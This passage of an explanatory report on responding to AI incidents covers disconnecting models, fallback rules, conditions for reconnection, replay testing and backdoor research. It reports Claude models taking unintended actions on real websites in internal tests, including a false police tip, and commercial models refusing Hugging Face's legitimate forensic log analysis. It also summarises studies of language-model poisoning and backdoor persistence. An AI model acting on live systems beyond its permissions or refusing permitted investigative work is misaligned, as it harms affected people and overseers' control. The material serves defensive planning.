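Anthropic, by contrast, kept its model running and cut only its connection to the internet. In a report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The actions included submitting real forms, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. It also plans closer monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

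Customers could still use Claude, so the disruption fell on Anthropic's own researchers. Tests that need the live web have to wait or use copies of websites. Copies are safer because a form submitted to one reaches nobody, but they may not show how a model behaves on sites that change or respond unexpectedly. It is unclear when live access will return.

The disconnection came long after some of the actions. In July, one Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

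Anthropic had already added a narrower, automatic control. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which the company published at the end of August, describes a classifier that monitors for models acting outside their test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent tests. This can find actions that live monitoring missed, but only after they have happened.

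The classifier interrupts only one task, so it can reasonably act without human approval. Suspending internet access interrupts every test that needs the web, but it also covers actions the classifier would miss. Anthropic could suspend access this widely because no customers were waiting for these tests. A company whose agents book travel on real websites would have to stop selling its product to do the same.

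### The responders' own AI tools

An organisation may also lose an AI tool that it needs for the response, as Hugging Face did after the breach of July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder using commercial language models accessed over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

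The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026), and they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

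Fixed rules could have done part of this job, such as listing every login from a known hostile address, but they could not have identified the purpose of thousands of unfamiliar commands. A second model is a better stand-in than rules for tasks like this.

Like any stand-in model, a model that analyses the log needs narrow permissions, because the intruder wrote part of the log and could have planted instructions in it. Investigators should also check a sample of the model's conclusions by hand.

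Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model that they can run themselves. It says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The advice is sound for a company with powerful computers, but some readers of the disclosure wondered how smaller organisations would manage. One option is to arrange access in advance with a forensic company that already has such a model.

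An operator that responds to an incident by cutting off its AI supplier may also disable the models its security team uses to sort alerts or read logs. Many playbooks would miss this problem because they list the models that serve customers, but perhaps not the ones the security team uses. A drill with realistic attack material would reveal the problem beforehand and show whether the supplier's filters block that material.

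### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Nobody had attacked the taxis, but the case is relevant because a cautious fallback made the disruption worse when a whole fleet used it at the same time.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars follow a fixed rule that human drivers also learn: they treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also sends staff a request to confirm that it should go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

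An invented example shows how quickly such a queue grows. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars send five a minute and there is no queue. During a power cut they send 60 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. If staff answer in order of arrival, a car that stops at a junction and needs only a quick confirmation will block it for 15 minutes before a person responds.

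Waymo paused its service that evening. It had the cars pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in groups, and resumed rides the next day. Waymo provided no replacement service during the pause, but passengers could take other transport where it was running.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars. It said it would adjust them to its current fleet size and give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could pass dead traffic lights more decisively. In effect, this meant relying more on the car and less on the human check.

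A chatbot that passes doubtful questions to staff could build up the same kind of queue during an attack. Its operator should decide beforehand what happens when the queue is full. For example, the chatbot could give customers a form and a realistic waiting time instead of leaving them in an open chat.

As with Amazon's caches, a small test would not have revealed the problem. The power cut had also congested the streets, which made each stopped taxi a bigger obstacle than usual.

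### How often did rules take over?

| Case | What stopped | What took over | When the service returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | The whole chat product | Nothing | After 11 days, with some connections later |
| Salesloft's main platform | Its link to Salesforce | Older data, imported files and manual entry | After at least a week |
| Grok | Public replies on X | Nothing | Within days |
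| Anthropic | Live internet access in internal tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Log analysis by commercial models | Another model on its own machines | It finished the analysis with the other model |
| Waymo | Taxi rides | Nothing, after a driving rule and staff checks had failed to cope | The next day |

Fixed rules did not take over from a disconnected model in any of these cases. Drift, Grok and Waymo's taxis were unavailable for a time. Salesloft's main platform and Anthropic's tests continued in a reduced form, and Hugging Face changed models. Fixed rules did not take over in the examples from Popchanovska and colleagues either. OpenAI left ChatGPT's users in Italy without the service, and people did the writing at CNET during the pause.

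Waymo comes closest to an exception, since its cars followed a fixed rule at dead traffic lights. But the rule was part of normal driving and did not replace the driving software. The rule also seems to have worked at most of the lights, and the delays came from the human check added to it.

The organisations generally took longer to notice that they should cut something off than to do it. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on the day it detected the problem, but the theft had by then gone on for about ten days. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip. OpenAI's own report on a training run in September 2026 describes the opposite: a monitor flagged the run within 12 minutes, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours later. xAI took hours both to notice its problem and to stop it.

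Fixed rules would not have helped much in most of these cases. Nobody can write rules for Grok's replies to arbitrary posts or for investigating an unfamiliar attack, and rules could not replace the model in Anthropic's tests, which exist to observe it. Drift is the exception, because a contact form could have done a useful part of the chatbot's work. Drift's customers could have prepared one in an afternoon if they had considered that the chatbot might become unavailable.

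None of the six cases involved a fraud score or a similar predictive model, which fixed rules can most naturally replace. This may be partly because such incidents are less likely to become public. A chatbot that insults people makes the news immediately, and a company that loses its customers' data usually has to tell them. A bank that switched to fixed rules for an afternoon and held a few thousand extra payments would have little reason to announce it, and some reason not to, since the information could help fraudsters.

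## When is it safe to reconnect the model?

Salesloft saw no sign of continuing malicious activity before it took Drift offline, but its investigators later found that the intrusion had lasted until that day. After staff disconnect a model, a lack of alerts is even weaker evidence that an attack has ended, because most alerts come from requests that reach the model, and those stop when the endpoint closes. Staff therefore can't tell from the lack of alerts whether an attacker has given up or is waiting for the service to return.

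The gateway's log shows whether anyone kept trying the attack while the fixed rules were running. Continued attempts are a good reason to wait, but a quiet log is only weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who finds a menu instead of the chatbot has little reason to keep sending prompts. Megas and colleagues also warn that attacks using AI could adapt to avoid detection, so a search for the original wording may miss a new version of the same attack.

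### Conditions for return

| Condition | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff have found and closed the entry route | They retrace the attacker's steps and see where these now fail | Nobody has used the route lately |
| Staff have replaced the credentials | The old keys fail at every service | A dashboard lists the old keys as deleted |
| Memory and document stores are clean | Staff rebuilt them from sources older than the attack | A search for the known attack text finds nothing |
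| The model's files are genuine | They match signed records stored elsewhere | Nobody noticed any tampering |
| The attack no longer works | Hundreds or thousands of varied replays fail | One replay fails |
| A named person has approved the return | A signed decision lists the remaining risks | Nobody objected in a meeting |

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes nearly all of these conditions in its steps for removing the cause and restoring the service. The order of some conditions matters, because if staff issue new credentials before they close the entry route, the intruder can steal those too.

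Deleting a poisoned document may not remove it from a chatbot's search. Many search systems store short passages from documents along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each passage means, and both can remain after the document is deleted. CoSAI advises operators to rebuild the embeddings as well as remove the poisoned data.

The security training organisation SANS distinguishes between proving that nobody tampered with the model's files and finding no evidence of tampering. Proof requires a hash that staff recorded and digitally signed before the incident, using a key the intruder could not reach. A match shows only that the file has not changed since then. If an attacker had already poisoned the training data, staff may have signed the hash of a poisoned model.

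CoSAI recommends leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Johnson reports that, under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, executives should learn of the relevant risks before they decide on a restart. In a bank or shop, the approver could get a one-page summary of what staff found, what they could not rule out and how many test attacks they ran.

### What repeated tests can establish

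A language model may resist an attack nine times and obey it the tenth, because its outputs vary. Staff therefore have to replay the attack many times. If it succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The right-hand column below shows what that bound would mean if an attacker tried 100 times.

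| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but 300 clean trials are too few to show that. Running 3,000 trials is more reasonable for an agent that can send money, and software can do it overnight.

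The trials also have to be varied. If staff test ten wordings 30 times each, they learn a lot about those ten and little about others. If they treat the ten as a sample of all possible wordings, ten clean results still leave an upper bound of about 26% on the share of wordings that cause a failure.

The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the tests. A real attacker sees what fails, changes the wording and keeps whatever works best, so the risk depends on how often the attacker's best attempt succeeds, and staff may never have tried that attempt. Staff can make the tests more like real attacks by having testers attack the repaired system with full knowledge of the repair. Limits on refunds and lookups should still remain in place after the model returns, because no number of trials can cover every attack.

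Repeated tests are least likely to catch a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Staff who do not know the trigger can run a million trials without activating the backdoor.

### Restoring, retraining or patching

Restoring a known-good version is quickest if an attacker changed the weights, the prompt or the settings, and staff know when it happened. Retraining is necessary if the training data was bad and no clean version is recent enough to use. A patch changes what surrounds the model, such as its permissions or filters. After a prompt injection, a patch is usually the only one of the three that helps, since the attack didn't change the model's files.

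Whether a company retrains a compromised model from scratch often depends on the time and money required. A bank can retrain a typical fraud-scoring model in hours or days. A company that built its agent on someone else's language model cannot repeat the original training, so for this company retraining means fine-tuning, or training the existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

Restoring and retraining both depend on knowing when the poisoning began. In the earlier example of a shop that retrained its recommendation model every month, the fake reviews were known to have started in mid-March, but in a real incident staff would have to work out the date. They could replay the attack against each stored version and look for the first one that misbehaves, but this gives only the latest possible starting date, because poisoned data can be present for some time before it has any effect.

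*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A large amount of clean data would therefore give little protection. If an attacker adds a few examples each week, several versions of the model might also test clean before there are enough poisoned examples for the attack to work.

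Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports some experiments in which a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples did not learn the backdoor, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The paper's explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the bad behaviour depends on, and clean examples make this clear because they lack the trigger. Staff who check training examples one at a time can therefore underestimate the danger, and a partial clean-up that leaves some poisoned examples among clean ones may not be safe.

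Records of who changed the training data, and when, are better evidence than the model's behaviour. Amazon Web Services (2026) notes in its slides that its customers lack such records, including model version history and logs of access to training data. Without these records, staff can select data by origin instead of date. For example, the shop could discard all reviews and retrain on purchases that match a card payment.

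### Does poisoned behaviour survive retraining?

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models that write software. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model tried to send a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. They then trained the models further on harmless tasks, as a company adapting a downloaded model would. They first used examples of successful work, then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

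| Model size (parameters) | Attack success at the start | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the differences between the last two columns are too small to be meaningful. The drop in the first round is real, but none of the models lost the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before the clean training, it still worked on the 7-billion-parameter model 74% of the time after the first round and 76% after the second. They point out that even rare activations can do harm if an attacker can keep trying.

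Poison from a model's original training can also survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that included the name "anthropic". The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had 32 attempts at each test prompt containing such a path, and it produced the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts. Smaller models were less susceptible, and a different trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so an operator who checks only that a restored model performs as well as before would not detect the backdoor.

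In May 2026, *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) said there was still no known way to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) have since reported some success without using the trigger. They trained a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into an 8-billion-parameter model and then trained it away, hoping that the original would go too. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When a model contained several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

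Huang and colleagues could measure this only because they planted the original backdoors themselves. An operator can follow the same steps but cannot check the result without knowing the trigger. Some of the improvement in such tests may also come from ordinary forgetting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) controls for this by training comparison models on text without triggers.

These experiments used fairly small models and backdoors that researchers designed, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial system. But they are enough to show that a round of clean fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. A bank should retrain its fraud model from scratch on data it can vouch for. A company with a poisoned language model should go back to weights from before the poisoning or start from a different model. If it can do neither, fine-tuning may lower the risk, but not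 enough to justify giving the agent back its full powers.

### A staged return

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the joint guidance by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, recommends introducing agents progressively, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*. The same approach suits an agent's return. These stages are for the invented shop's assistant:

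| Stage | What the assistant may do | Stop condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel running | Propose answers and actions, which the gateway records but does not use | It proposes an action like the one that caused the incident |
| Small share | Answer 1% of customers, without tools | Staff confirm that it obeyed a planted instruction |
| Read-only tools | Answer everyone and look up orders | It requests an order that belongs to another customer |
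| Full function | Issue refunds within a daily cap | It proposes a refund that nobody is owed, or total refunds reach the cap |

If a stop condition occurs, the gateway sends everyone back to the rules. A person, not a timer, decides when each stage begins.

Parallel running is safe but misses some attacks. The attacker sees only the rules' answers, so they cannot adjust an attack to the model. An agent also cannot move on to its second action without the result of its first, so an attack that needs several steps may not show up unless staff supply simulated results.

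In the second stage, the shop should choose customers at random and keep each in the same group, because otherwise an attacker could reconnect until a request reached the model. The stage also has to last more than one day, since a single quiet day is weak evidence. If 100 hostile sessions arrive each day from different accounts, a model serving 1% of customers receives about one of them. The chance that it receives none is 37% on a single day and 5% over three days.

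The stop condition has to allow for false alarms. If the trial covers 1% of a million daily sessions, the earlier detector, with its false alarm rate of 0.1%, would flag about ten harmless sessions a day. If any one of those alerts could end the trial, the assistant would never return, so a person has to confirm an alert before it stops the trial.

A fraud-scoring model has no tools to make read-only, so in its middle stage the bank can block any payment that either the model or the rules flag. Megas and colleagues recommend checking a restored model's accuracy and false alarm rate, and testing it for residual poisoning, before declaring operations normal. Their recommendation is for AI used in cyber defence, but it applies just as well to fraud detection.

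### What the fallback period leaves behind

Suppose the shop's menu sends 600 questions a day to staff, who can answer 400. After two weeks, 2,800 questions are waiting. Even if the assistant then takes every new question, staff need another seven days to answer the backlog. The assistant could clear it faster, but the backlog may contain the original attack, so the assistant should work through it with read-only tools and leave refunds to people.

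The bank must review the effects of its fixed rules, which blocked about 10,000 legitimate payments a day, or 140,000 in two weeks. That is too many to examine individually, so it can start with customers it blocked repeatedly and with lasting consequences, such as a frozen account or a fraud warning on someone's file. It also has to review the decisions the model made between the start of the attack and the disconnection, but it won't know how far back to go if nobody can date the start.

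The least visible after-effect of running on fixed rules is distorted training data for the next model. The bank never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, because no money moves and no cardholder disputes it. On a normal day, the bank's rules block 500 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones. If the bank recorded every blocked payment as fraud, 95% of those labels would be wrong, and the new model would learn to imitate the emergency rules. If it left blocked payments out, the model would see few examples of the kinds of payments the rules block, such as large purchases from new phones.

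To avoid this, the bank can let through a random 1% of the payments its rules would block and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute. That is about 105 payments a day, five of them fraudulent, at a cost of $1,000. In training, each payment let through this way counts 100 times, to stand for the payments the bank did block. The bank should exclude cards it knows are stolen, and may want to set a low limit on the amounts. During a heavy attack the experiment costs more, and phoning a sample of cardholders may be better.

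### When nobody finds the cause

Investigators may never learn how an attacker manipulated a model, so waiting for a full explanation could keep a useful service offline indefinitely. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns about this kind of excessive suspension.

Alternatively, staff can replace everything the attacker could have touched. They set up new machines, issue new credentials, download the weights again from the original supplier and check the supplier's signature. They give the model an empty memory and load only documents whose origin they can confirm. This removes many possible causes without staff having to find out which one was responsible, but it does not help if the supplier's model was poisoned from the start or the attack works through ordinary customer messages.

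The attack may recur, so the operator should decide how much harm would be tolerable. If the shop caps refunds at $2,000 a day and running without the assistant costs $3,000 a day, reconnecting is worthwhile even if thieves take the full $2,000 every day. This works only if the cap is enforced outside the model. A hospital whose assistant leaked patient records has no comparable cap, because leaking even one record can do lasting damage. It could reconnect the assistant for general questions but permanently block its access to the records.
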